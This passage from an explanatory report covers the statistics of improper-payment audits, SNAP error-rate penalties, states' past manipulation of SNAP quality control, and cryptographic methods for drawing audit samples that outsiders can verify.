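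A new method can change a rate even more. The estimated rate for a group of rental housing programs rose from about 0.3% to 26.4% in a year, and the housing department attributed the increase to a revised estimation method. Either one of the two methods was badly wrong or they measured different things, so the increase is not evidence that the programs became less accurate.

The government-wide total also depends on which programs have estimates. It rose by $24.3 billion in 2025, but $16.2 billion of the new total came from four programs that had no separate estimate the year before. The largest was the Shuttered Venue program, at $10.1 billion. Some of the $16.2 billion may not be new, because the Social Security Administration had previously combined Disability Insurance, one of the four, with another program. Together with the $4.3 billion increase from the new housing method, these changes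 come to $20.5 billion. The total can also fall for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A pandemic fund for restaurants had an estimate of more than $1 billion in 2024 and none in 2025, because it had stopped spending money.

The total entirely leaves out Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which provides cash aid to poor families. The health department says the law prevents it from requiring states to provide the data it needs. GAO asked Congress in 2022 to consider changing the law, but Congress had not done so by April 2026. TANF spent about $16.5 billion in 2025, so it would add $1.0 billion to the total at Medicaid's error rate and $5.4 billion at the tax credit's rate.

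Congress may change what agencies count. In 2026 the House passed the *Zeroing Out Monetary Benefits Improperly Expended Act* and sent it to the Senate, according to the office of Rep. Palmer, who supports the bill. The bill would focus estimates on overpayments that cause the government a financial loss. A correct payment that broke an administrative rule, known as a technically improper payment, would no longer count unless the rule was needed to establish eligibility or verify the amount. Leaving out underpayments and technically improper payments would have reduced the 2025 total by up to $18.4 billion, or about 10%, without correcting any payments. The change would also draw attention away from people who received less than the law entitled them to.

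An estimate can meet OMB's statistical requirements and still rely on weak assumptions. GAO's *Small Business Administration*, released in November 2026, examined the SBA's improper payment estimates for four loan programs from 2020 to 2024. The estimates met the basic requirements, but the SBA had not documented its reasons for key decisions, including its assumption that small and large loans were equally likely to be improper. It also had not considered whether its estimates for two pandemic programs reflected known fraud risks.

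Such an assumption does little harm, even if wrong, when it only guides how many loans reviewers draw from each size group. But it can bias the estimate when it replaces the review of a group. Suppose an agency reviews only large loans and assumes that small ones have the same error rate. If the true rates are 2% for large loans and 10% for small ones, and each group has half the money, the agency will report 2% when the true overall rate is 6%, and the confidence interval will not reflect this error.

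### Reclaiming money from one provider

A national sample identifies few of the individual overpayments that an agency could recover. To reclaim money from a particular clinic, auditors can use extrapolation, which means drawing a random sample of the clinic's claims, estimating the total overpayment and demanding repayment based on that estimate rather than only on the overpayments found in the sample.

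Suppose a clinic submitted 10,000 claims, and reviewers check 100 of them. The average overpayment is $40 per claim, with a standard deviation of $120. The estimated total is $400,000, and its standard error is

10,000 × $120 / √100 = $120,000

If auditors demanded $400,000 and followed the same practice with many clinics, they would charge about half of them too much. The inspector general of the US health department therefore customarily recommends repayment at the lower limit of a two-sided 90% confidence interval. For this clinic, that is

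$400,000 − 1.645 × $120,000 = $203,000

The demand should exceed the true overpayment in only about 5% of such audits. In a national estimate, however, errors in either direction are equally unwelcome, so agencies report the middle of the interval. If they reported the lower limit, the published rate would nearly always be too low. CERT's figure for 2025, for example, would have been about $26 billion instead of $28.8 billion.

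Using the lower limit also means the government recovers less when the sample is imprecise. With 400 reviews instead of 100, the standard error would fall to $60,000 and the demand would rise to about $301,000 if the average and standard deviation stayed the same. The 300 extra reviews would bring in another $99,000, so they would be worthwhile if each cost less than about $330. This gives auditors a reason to take larger samples, whereas the 10% rule for national estimates can reward smaller ones.

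Missing documents also have more serious consequences here. Each sampled claim represents 100 claims, so if reviewers reject one $150 claim because the clinic cannot find a record, the estimated overpayment rises by $15,000. The clinic therefore has a strong reason to look for the record and to challenge individual findings.

The usual formula can fail when nearly every claim is wrong. If reviewers check 30 claims of equal value and reject all of them, the standard error is zero and the lower limit equals the clinic's entire billing. The same problem occurs when a sample contains no errors, and the exact method solves it in both cases. Here it gives 95% confidence that at least 90% of the clinic's claims were wrong, so the auditors should demand no more than 90% of the money.

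## SNAP: when penalties depend on a sampled error rate

From October 2027, the federal government will charge each US state between 0% and 15% of the cost of its SNAP food benefits, depending on an error rate estimated from a sample of about 1,000 cases. When auditors reclaim money from a clinic, they usually demand only the lower limit of their estimate, but states will not have that protection.

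### Two rounds of review

State staff carry out the first round. *§ 275.11 Sampling*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires a state with at least 60,000 households on SNAP to select 2,400 of them a year, or as few as 1,020 if it promises not to challenge its error rate on grounds of sample size. The smallest states must select at least 300. The US Department of Agriculture's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Quality Control Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2025) reports that no state selected more than 1,405 cases in 2023, so the large states evidently all chose the lower minimum.

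The rule recommends taking every kth household after a random start, with about a twelfth of the sample drawn each month. Reviewers may not replace a selected household, because households that are hard to reach may have different error rates. The sampling frame excludes households whose members have all died or left the state, those on disaster benefits, and some that are appealing a decision. It also excludes households under investigation for intentional violations, which is one reason the results cannot measure fraud.

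Federal staff then re-review some of the completed cases to guard against lenient or biased state reviews. USDA published no national rates for 2015 and 2016 because of concerns about such reviews. A state that disputes a federal finding has 20 days to request arbitration.

In 2023, states completed 45,909 reviews and federal staff re-reviewed 17,311 of them, or 38%, according to USDA's annual report. This fits the targets in eCFR's *§ 275.3 Federal monitoring*, which are 400 re-reviews in a large state and 150 in the smallest. Other published figures differ. Bauer and Schanzenbach, two economists who study SNAP, put the share at about a third in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance* (2026), while USDA's *SNAP Quality Control* says it is about half. "Half" is about right only for very small programs, such as Wyoming's, where federal staff re-reviewed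 166 of 303 cases.

### The regression estimator

USDA combines the two rounds with a formula in eCFR's *§ 275.23 Determination of State agency program performance*:

y′ = y + b(X − x)

Here y is the average overpayment that federal staff found in the re-reviewed cases, x is the average that the state found in those same cases, and X is the state's average for its full sample. The factor b measures how closely federal findings follow the state's.

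Suppose the state found an average overpayment of $30 per household in its full sample and $28 in the subsample that federal staff re-reviewed. The federal staff found $31 in that subsample. If b is 0.9, the estimate is $31 + 0.9 × ($30 − $28) = $32.80. With an average benefit of $330, the overpayment rate is 9.9%. USDA calculates the underpayment rate in the same way and adds the two.

This works like the difference estimator, with the state's findings in place of an AI tool's scores. In California in 2023, the 354 federal re-reviews alone would have given a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. Combining them with the state's 907 reviews reduced it to 1.26 points.

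Unfinished reviews are a separate problem. States completed only about 84% of their reviews in 2023, often because they could not get the information they needed. If a state completes less than 98%, USDA raises each of its two rates by

2 × (1 − C) × S

where C is the share completed and S is the standard error of the corresponding rate in the state's sample. This amounts to assuming that the missing cases have an error rate two standard errors higher than the others. The true difference could be much larger. Suppose a state completes 76% of its reviews, as California did, and finds a 12% error rate. If the missing cases really have a rate of 24%, the overall rate is 14.9%, but the adjustment raises the estimate only to about 12.6%.

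### What counts as an error

The payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by the benefits paid. It excludes monthly errors of up to $58, the tolerance USDA set for fiscal year 2026, but counts larger errors in full.

The error rate is weighted by dollars rather than by case. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* gives the results of 964 state reviews from fiscal year 2024. Reviewers found errors in 189 cases (19.6%), but the errors came to $48,624 of $329,764 in benefits (14.7%).

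Rule changes also affect the error rate. When the government raised the tolerance from $25 to $50 in 2009, that change alone lowered the rate by an estimated 15%, according to the anti-hunger group FRAC (2025). A 2022 change had the opposite effect. CBPP's *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System* explains that certain procedural mistakes now make the entire benefit count as an overpayment, even if the household received the right amount.

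The formula also counts an overpayment as a smaller error than an underpayment of the same amount. *How Fixing SNAP's Payment Error Rate Formula Would Change State Cost Shares* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, gives the example of a household entitled to $300. If the state pays $400, the error is 25% of the payment, but if it pays $200, the error is 50%. Dividing by the correct benefit would give 33% in both cases. It would also have raised states' 2025 rates by an average of 0.92 percentage points.

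The payment error rate excludes wrongful denials. States draw a separate sample of decisions to deny, suspend or end benefits, with at least 680 or 800 cases a year in large states. In 2023, USDA found errors in 44.52% of such decisions. This rate counts a correct denial as an error if the notice to the household is unclear, so it is not the share of people wrongly refused.

A state can therefore lower its payment error rate by refusing applicants whose eligibility is uncertain, even if many of them are entitled to benefits. *Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth, 2026) reports that the number of people on SNAP fell by 10% between June 2025 and April 2026. But the law that created the new charge also tightened SNAP's work requirements, so the fall alone does not show that states are refusing eligible people to avoid the charge.

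### The new charge

USDA (2026) reported on June 24, 2026, that the national payment error rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion. GAO had listed 10.9% for the same year in a report published that April. GAO's figure is almost certainly the previous year's measurement, since it predates USDA's release and matches the 10.93% that USDA (2025) announced for fiscal year 2024.

Until now the federal government has paid for all SNAP benefits. *An Act To provide for reconciliation* (2025), also known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, bases each state's share of the cost on its payment error rate.

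| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

For fiscal year 2028, which starts in October 2027, a state can choose between its 2025 and 2026 rates. After that, the charge depends on the rate from three years earlier. A state that pays out $1 billion in benefits would owe $100 million at a rate of 9.99% and $150 million at 10.00%.

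States with very high rates get a temporary exemption. A state can delay paying until as late as fiscal year 2030 if its rate multiplied by 1.5 exceeds 20%, so the rate must be above about 13.33%, according to Ballotpedia. For now, a state at 13.4% would owe nothing, while a state at 13.3% would owe the maximum. On 2025 rates, nine states would owe nothing because their rates are below 6%, six states and the District of Columbia would be exempt because their rates are so high, and the other 35 states would have to pay.

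### How much depends on chance

Bauer and Schanzenbach found that the average standard error of a state's estimated error rate in 2023 was about 1.1 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval is about 4.4 points wide, more than twice the width of the 5% and 10% bands. They calculated how often a new sample would put each state in each band if its 2023 estimate were exactly right.

Montana's estimate was 6.04%. With a new sample, the state would have had a 51.8% chance of falling in the 5% band and a 47.8% chance of paying nothing. California's estimate was 13.40%, just inside the exemption. With a new sample, it would have had a 52.1% chance of paying nothing and a 47.5% chance of paying 15% of its regular benefits that year, or about $1.7 billion.

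Montana and California are extreme cases because their estimates were so close to a boundary. But even a state in the middle of a band often gets the wrong charge. The table shows the chances after the exemption ends, assuming a standard error of 1.1 points.

| True error rate | Pays 0% | Pays 5% | Pays 10% | Pays 15% | Average charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82% | 18% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.9% |
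| 7% | 18% | 64% | 18% | 0.3% | 5.0% |
| 9% | 0.3% | 18% | 64% | 18% | 10.0% |
| 11% | 0% | 0.3% | 18% | 82% | 14.1% |

Bauer and Schanzenbach go further and argue that year-to-year changes reflect sampling luck more than changes in how states run the program. That is plausible for a move of one or two points, but not for all the changes in USDA's data. Between 2022 and 2023, six states' rates moved by more than six points, and New Jersey's rose from 6.24% to 35.70%. Five states have also stayed below 6% every year since 2022. The sample is large enough to distinguish Idaho, at 3.42%, from New Jersey, but too small to distinguish 9% from 10%, a difference that can cost a state 5% of its benefits.

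### The older penalty

SNAP already had a penalty that allowed for sampling error, and APHSA (2025), an association of state human services agencies, notes that the new law leaves it in place. USDA penalizes a state only if, for at least two years in a row, there is a 95% statistical probability that its error rate exceeds 105% of the national rate. In practice, the lower confidence bound has to be above that limit.

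In 2023 the limit was 1.05 × 11.68%, or 12.3%. California's estimate of 13.40% was above that, but its lower bound was 13.40% − 1.645 × 1.26%, or 11.3%, so the state did not exceed the limit for penalty purposes. Pennsylvania did, with an estimate of 16.61% and a lower bound of 14.3%, and it had also exceeded the previous year's limit.

The older penalty is much smaller too. It equals 10% of the state's benefits multiplied by the amount by which its rate exceeds 6%. Pennsylvania paid out $3.72 billion in benefits, so its penalty was

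10% × $3.72 billion × (16.61% − 6%) = $39.5 million

Seven states incurred penalties totaling $102 million for 2023. Under the new law, once the exemption ends, the same rate would cost Pennsylvania alone about $558 million a year.

### The case for charging states

USDA's main reason for the charge is to hold states accountable. States decide who gets SNAP and how much, but the federal government has paid for their mistakes. USDA wants "real financial consequences" for states that mismanage the money. According to Debt Dispatch's *$10 Billion in Improper SNAP Payments Reflects the Program’s Broken Incentive Structure*, overpayments made up more than 87% of the errors in 2025, or $8.8 billion.

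Supporters also point out that states have had lower error rates in the past. AEI's *SNAP’s New Cost Share Requirement Is a Blunt, But Necessary Tool* (2026) gives an average of 6.6% for 2017–2019, although the rule on procedural mistakes has changed since then. AEI's *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach* (2026) adds that overpayments hurt the households that receive them, because states have to try to reclaim the money, often by cutting later benefits.

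Sampling error weakens this incentive but does not remove it. In the table, a state that lowers its true error rate from 9% to 7% halves its average charge. But a state has to balance its budget every year, and if it makes that improvement from one year to the next, there is a 27% chance that its charge will not fall.

### Would better statistics solve the problem?

If every large state reviewed 2,400 cases instead of 1,020, and federal re-reviews grew in proportion, the standard error would fall from about 1.1 to 0.7 points. A state in the middle of a band would then get the right charge 84% of the time instead of 64%. Increasing only the federal re-reviews would reduce the standard error only slightly. In California, re-reviewing every completed case would have lowered it from 1.26 to about 1.16 points.

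Narrowing the 95% interval to the width of a two-point band would take about 4.6 times as many reviews. Bauer and Schanzenbach estimate that the current reviews take roughly nine hours per case and cost about $100 million a year, so the cost would rise to about $460 million. That is a lot for an audit, but much less than the $11 billion a year that AEI expects states to owe if their error rates do not improve. Even with the additional reviews, a state with a true error rate of 9.9% would land in the top band 42% of the time.

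Averaging three years of results would reduce the standard error to about 0.64 points without extra reviews, if the true rate stayed the same. But like Medicaid's national rate, the average would take three years to fully reflect an improvement. Because the charge already lags by three years, the full saving would not reach the state's budget until the sixth year.

Using the lower confidence bound, as the older penalty does, would limit a state's chance of paying more than its true rate justified to about 5%. The federal government would bear the cost of the resulting underpayments. At the average standard error, the bound is 1.8 percentage points below the estimate, so a state with a true rate of 7% would pay nothing 77% of the time.

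Using the lower bound would also reward states for imprecise audits. In 2023, it would have taken 0.9 points off Wisconsin's rate and 3.2 points off that of Delaware, which had completed only 42% of its reviews. Congress could prevent this by requiring a minimum number of completed reviews or applying the same deduction to every state.

A sliding scale would remove the jumps. Suppose a state's share rose steadily, by 2.5% of benefits for each point of error above 5%, up to the same 15% maximum. A difference of 0.01 points would then cost a state with $1 billion in benefits $250,000 instead of $50 million. But for a state with a true rate of 9%, chance would still typically move the charge by just under 3% of benefits, almost as much as under the bands. To reduce that variation, Congress would have to lower the charge per point of error or pay for more precise estimates.

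Bauer and Schanzenbach want Congress to repeal the charge, and argue that neither delaying it nor using confidence intervals would be enough. In a December 3 letter, *NGA Letter on SNAP Payment Error Rate Penalties* (2026), the National Governors Association and eight other groups urged Congress to act before its session ended to postpone the charge. A day earlier, Turman argued against a delay in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors* (2026), saying it would let states with high error rates keep billing federal taxpayers.

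Some of the states' complaints are not about sample size. The National Governors Association's *Local, State Coalition Presses Congress for Urgent SNAP Fix* objects that the error rates will include months disrupted by a government shutdown and late federal guidance. A larger sample would give a more precise error rate for those months, but Congress would still have to decide whether states should pay for the errors.

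## Who draws the sample and who can check the draw

Each state draws its own SNAP sample and carries out the first round of reviews. From October 2027 it will also save money if its error rate is low, as Lieb (2026) reports in *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates*. Any insurer, agency or AI company that audits itself has a similar conflict of interest. Random sampling does not remove the conflict, because the organization can still bias the result before, during or after the draw.

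### Six places where bias can enter

| Step | What a dishonest auditee could do |
|---|---|
| Defining the frame | Leave out a group of decisions with many errors |
| Drawing the sample | Draw several samples and report the best one |
| Dropping cases | Claim that reviewers could not finish the cases with errors |
| Supplying records | Withhold or rewrite the documents that reveal an error |
| Judging errors | Look for excuses only when a decision seems wrong |
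| Treating sampled cases differently | Take special care with a case once staff know it is in the sample |

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, 500 of them about self-employed applicants. It gets 20% of those 500 wrong and 0.5% of the rest, so its overall error rate is about 1.5%. If a clerk clicks "approve" on each of the 500, the agency can call them human decisions and leave them out of the sampling frame. The reported rate then falls to about 0.5%, even if the draw is random.

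An agency can also understate its error rate by drawing several samples and reporting only the one with the fewest errors. At a true error rate of 2%, a sample of 250 contains five errors on average. The best of five such samples contains an average of 2.6 errors, or about 1%.

Dropping cases is even more effective. Say that reviewers check a valid random sample of 1,000 decisions and find 100 errors, a rate of 10%. The agency then drops 50 of the wrong cases, claiming that the claimants did not return its calls. The reported rate is

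50 / 950 = 5.3%

If the true error rate is p and the auditee drops a share d of the wrong cases and none of the right ones, the reported rate is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd). In one example, the usual 95% interval runs from 3.8% to 6.7% and excludes the true rate. A larger sample would narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

With 95% of reviews complete and equal benefits in every case, SNAP's adjustment for unfinished reviews would add only 0.07 percentage points to this result. Under the new charge, a state that belongs in the top band would pay nothing because of the false rate.

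An auditor can protect against this by counting every missing case as an error, which gives the correct 10% here. But if an honest agency lost 50 cases at random, the same rule would overstate its error rate at about 14.5%.

### How states lowered their SNAP error rates

USDA paid bonuses to the states with the lowest and most improved SNAP error rates until Congress ended the bonuses in 2018. From 2008, Julie Osnes Consulting, a South Dakota firm, advised several states on lowering their rates. Agri-Pulse's *States fiddle with SNAP error rates to win bonuses from USDA* (2017) reports that Wisconsin's error rate fell from 7.38% to 1.1% in a year. The firm and its main contractor received 15% of the state's bonus, about $429,000.

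Virginia was one of two states that later admitted what they had done. According to the Department of Justice's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million*, the state hired the firm in 2010 to train its reviewers to "use whatever means necessary" to find a decision correct or, if they could not, to find a reason to drop the case. Reviewers objected that this broke federal rules, and the state admitted that a manager pressured and intimidated them into complying. Virginia received unearned bonuses for 2011 to 2013.

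The Department of Justice's *Wisconsin Department of Health Services Agrees to Pay Nearly $7 Million* lists six practices that Wisconsin admitted. Among other things, the state discouraged people from cooperating with reviewers so that it could drop their cases, asked leading questions, and gave extra scrutiny only to cases with errors. It also left verifying information out of the documents it made available to USDA.

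Later settlements are weaker evidence because they resolved allegations without a finding of liability. Florida paid the most, $17.5 million, and gave up another $14.7 million in bonuses (Department of Justice, *Florida Department of Children and Families Agrees to Pay $17.5 Million*). Osnes and her firm paid $751,571 over claims that their advice caused states to submit false data (Department of Justice, *Consultant Agrees to Pay $751,571 to Settle False Claims Act Liability*). When it announced Tennessee's settlement, the government had recovered more than $67 million from eight states and the consultant (Department of Justice, *Tennessee Department of Human Services Agrees to Pay $6.8 Million*).

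In a 2015 audit of eight states, the USDA Office of Inspector General found that consultants or state committees in all eight had tried to reduce errors that reviewers had already identified. In one case, a consultant suggested averaging a household's child support over a longer period and asking about child-care costs that the household had never reported. This cut the error from $164 to $84. One state sent 53 error cases to its committee, which reduced or removed the errors in 16 of them and lowered the state's error rate from 3.45% to 2.91%.

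Reviewers may legitimately double-check an error, but doing so only for errors biases the estimate, because it corrects the reviewers' mistakes that counted against the state and leaves those in its favor.

The inspector general also found that error rates in seven states fell by an average of 55% between the year before each state hired a consultant and the year after. The USDA agency that runs SNAP objected that other factors might have contributed. The objection is reasonable because a state is more likely to hire a consultant after an unusually bad year, and its rate might have fallen anyway. But chance is unlikely to explain a fall as large as Wisconsin's, which was more than six percentage points.

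The agency also complained that the auditors had examined less than 2% of the cases. As with any random sample, the percentage hardly matters. The 140 cases they examined were too few for precise estimates, but much of the evidence came from contracts, consultants' reports and reviewers' own notes.

Federal re-reviews should have corrected some of this bias. USDA's regression formula starts with the errors that federal staff find in their subsample. If a state marked every case correct, the estimate would equal the federal finding. False state findings alone would therefore make the estimate less precise, but not too low. The correction fails when cases with errors drop out before the comparison, or when federal staff rely on a file from which the state has removed the evidence.

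USDA's *Provisions To Improve the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program's Quality Control System* (2023) reports that USDA examined all 53 agencies that run SNAP and could validate the data from only 11. More than half of the agencies had failed to give federal staff complete case information. An internal memo, USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Fiscal Year 2015 Quality Control Error Rate*, reports that records were destroyed in Alaska and that managers in Virginia and Montana told staff to break federal rules.

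Because of these findings, USDA published no national error rate for 2015 or 2016. The rate rose from 3.66% in 2014 to 6.3% in 2017, and USDA (2018) attributed the increase largely to better measurement. If better measurement explains the whole increase, the 2014 figure missed about 42% of errors by dollar value.

### What has changed since

The rules now cover several of the six steps. A state needs federal approval for its sampling plan, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Performance Reporting System* requires it to keep its sampling frames and sample lists for three years. Before a state talks to a contractor about a sampled case, it must give USDA 24 hours' notice and let federal staff join the discussion. Federal staff have access to the states' computer systems and look at every case a state reports as unfinished or exempt from review. If a state has sampled incorrectly, USDA can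 correct its error rate or assign a new one.

Other checks are limited. USDA aims to evaluate at least two states' quality-control systems a year, but at two a year, covering all 53 agencies would take more than 26 years. In 2023 it proposed that reviewers should not share an immediate supervisor with the staff whose decisions they check. It also proposed treating a case as a total error if the state could not verify it. USDA's *Withdrawal* (2025) explains that the department dropped the proposal so that it could consider additional provisions. Neither protection is therefore in place, even though states now face a larger financial incentive than the old bonuses.

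### A draw that outsiders can check

An auditee can prove that it did not choose the sampled cases. The proof relies on a cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing one comma changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. For a system that makes a million decisions a day, the draw could work like this:

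1. At the end of the day, the agency numbers its decisions and publishes the total and a single fingerprint of the whole list. This commits it to the list without revealing the contents.
2. Afterwards, someone produces a random seed in public. The seed is a long number that nobody could have predicted.
3. A published program converts the seed into 250 case numbers. For the first draw, it hashes the seed followed by the number 1, divides the result by a million and adds one to the remainder. It continues with 2, 3 and so on, skipping repeats.
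4. The agency hands over those 250 files, and the auditor checks them against the fingerprint. Anyone can rerun the program to confirm the case numbers.

A Merkle tree lets the auditor do the check in the last step without all million files, which an ordinary fingerprint would require. The agency hashes each file, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until only one fingerprint, the root, is left. For a million files this takes 20 rounds, so the agency can prove that a file belongs to the list by supplying 20 other fingerprints. The unsampled files stay private if the agency adds a random string to each file before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could guess the contents of a short record and test the guess.

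The seed has to be chosen after the commitment. Suppose 2% of the decisions are wrong and the agency knows which ones. If it could pick the seed itself, it could keep trying seeds until one gave a sample of 250 with no errors. This would take about 156 attempts on average, which a computer could do almost instantly.

The seed must also be long. With a four-digit seed there are only 10,000 possible samples, and the agency could work them all out in advance. About 82,000 of the million positions on the list would not appear in any of these samples, so the agency could hide its wrong decisions there.

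Election audits offer a working model. In Colorado, counties submit their ballot manifests and a hash of the voting machines' records before state officials roll ten-sided dice at a public meeting to produce a 20-digit seed. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* likewise recommends feeding a truly random seed into a secure generator, such as one based on SHA-256.

Rolling dice every day would be tedious, so an agency that audits daily can use a public randomness beacon instead, announcing in advance which value it will use. NIST runs a beacon that publishes 512 random bits every minute, with a digital signature and a link to the previous value. It would be an awkward choice for auditing another part of the US government, because users have to trust that nobody at NIST leaks or manipulates the numbers. The League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and other organizations, runs a beacon that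 no single member can control.

*Bernoulli Ballot Polling* describes a way to sample without a complete list, by giving each ballot the same independent chance of selection. An auditor could sample decisions this way as they arrive. At a million decisions a day, a chance of one in 4,000 would select about 250. But the auditee must not learn the random seed before making the decisions, or it could calculate which ones the auditor will review.

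### What a verified draw leaves open

A verified draw shows that the cases were selected at random from the committed list and that the files have not changed since the commitment. Wisconsin could not have removed a document from a committed file unnoticed, but it could still have asked leading questions or discouraged people from cooperating.

A sample drawn from the agency's list also misses decisions that the agency never logged. One remedy is to give every claimant a receipt with a case number and let them check that the list includes their decision. If the list omits 1% of decisions and 300 randomly chosen claimants check, there is a 95% chance that at least one finds their decision missing. This check doesn't cover claimants who never received a decision, because they have no receipt.

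Records can also be false from the start. If a program logs the wrong income or a made-up reason for a refusal, the fingerprint will still match the false record. Prompt commitments leave less time to rewrite a file, but they cannot show that the original was wrong.

Finally, a system may behave differently when someone tests it. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in Volkswagen diesel cars detected official emissions tests from signals such as steering wheel position. The cars ran their full emissions controls during the tests, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Even a random sample of these cars would have passed in the laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road.

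Auditors of automated decisions face the same danger if they submit test claims that the system can recognize, or announce the audit week in advance. They can avoid the first problem by sampling real decisions after the system has made them, and reduce the second by auditing on unpredictable dates. CERT's delay in telling Medicare's payment contractor which claims it has sampled serves a similar purpose.

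### Who selects the cases under existing law

| Audit duty | Who selects the cases | Probability sample of decisions required? |
|---|---|---|
| SNAP quality control | The state, then federal staff for the re-reviews | Yes |
| Unemployment insurance (BAM) | The state | Yes |
| Traditional Medicare (CERT) | A federal contractor | Yes |
| EU Digital Services Act | An auditor that the platform hires and pays | No |
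| New York City's law on automated hiring tools | Usually nobody, since the auditor analyzes existing data on applicants | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An independent auditor | Apparently not |

The requirement in the first three programs comes from rules about public spending, not about AI, and it applies whether a person or software made the decision. For SNAP, the Code of Federal Regulations requires any sampling design a state chooses to conform to accepted statistical theory.

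The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result, which would rule out an arrangement like the one in Wisconsin. Auditors can test samples, but the Act does not require them to estimate an error rate from a probability sample of decisions. It also requires providers that use automated content moderation to publish indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate, but does not specify a sampling method.

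The Act does help with the sampling frame. Online platforms, except small ones, must send their reasons for removing or restricting content to a public database, so an outsider can draw a random sample of those decisions without asking the platform for a list. The database does not cover content that a platform wrongly left online, and the outsider may not be able to see the removed posts.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers of frontier AI models to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law covers the companies that build the most powerful models, not the agencies and insurers that use software to decide individual cases. An auditor could find that a developer follows its safety procedures without showing how often a benefits system built on its model is wrong.

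### How much independence is worth paying for

A National Academy panel recommended in 1987 that federal staff take over all SNAP reviews, and in 2015 the inspector general urged USDA to consider the same change. The states conduct roughly 45,500 reviews a year. At nine hours each and the wage USDA uses in its estimate, these reviews cost about $11.4 million a year, which is less than Florida's settlement, although Bauer and Schanzenbach's estimate for the whole system is much higher. Under a federal takeover, much of the work would move from the states to the federal government rather than add to the total.

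A better argument for keeping the states involved is that their reviewers know the local rules and computer systems. SNAP's rules are complicated enough that the inspector general and the agency that runs the program disagreed about what some of them meant. Privacy is also a concern because the files contain wages, medical costs and family details. An outside auditor needs legal access only to the sampled files, and a duty to protect them.

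These objections apply mainly to the reviews. An outsider can draw the sample at almost no cost and without knowing benefits law, so an auditee has little excuse for keeping control of the draw. The outsider can also decide which cases may be dropped and record the reasons.

Rechecking a small random subsample of the reviews can expose large-scale concealment. Suppose a sample of 1,000 cases contains 100 errors, and the state correctly reports 50 but marks the other 50 wrong decisions as right. An outsider who rechecks 100 cases chosen at random from the 950 marked right has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one hidden error, and will find about five on average. At nine hours per case, this takes 900 hours, compared with 9,000 to repeat the whole audit. Honest reviewers also miss errors, so finding a few does not prove cheating. The outsider also has to get evidence directly from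 households and employers, because rereading an edited file would only repeat the first result.
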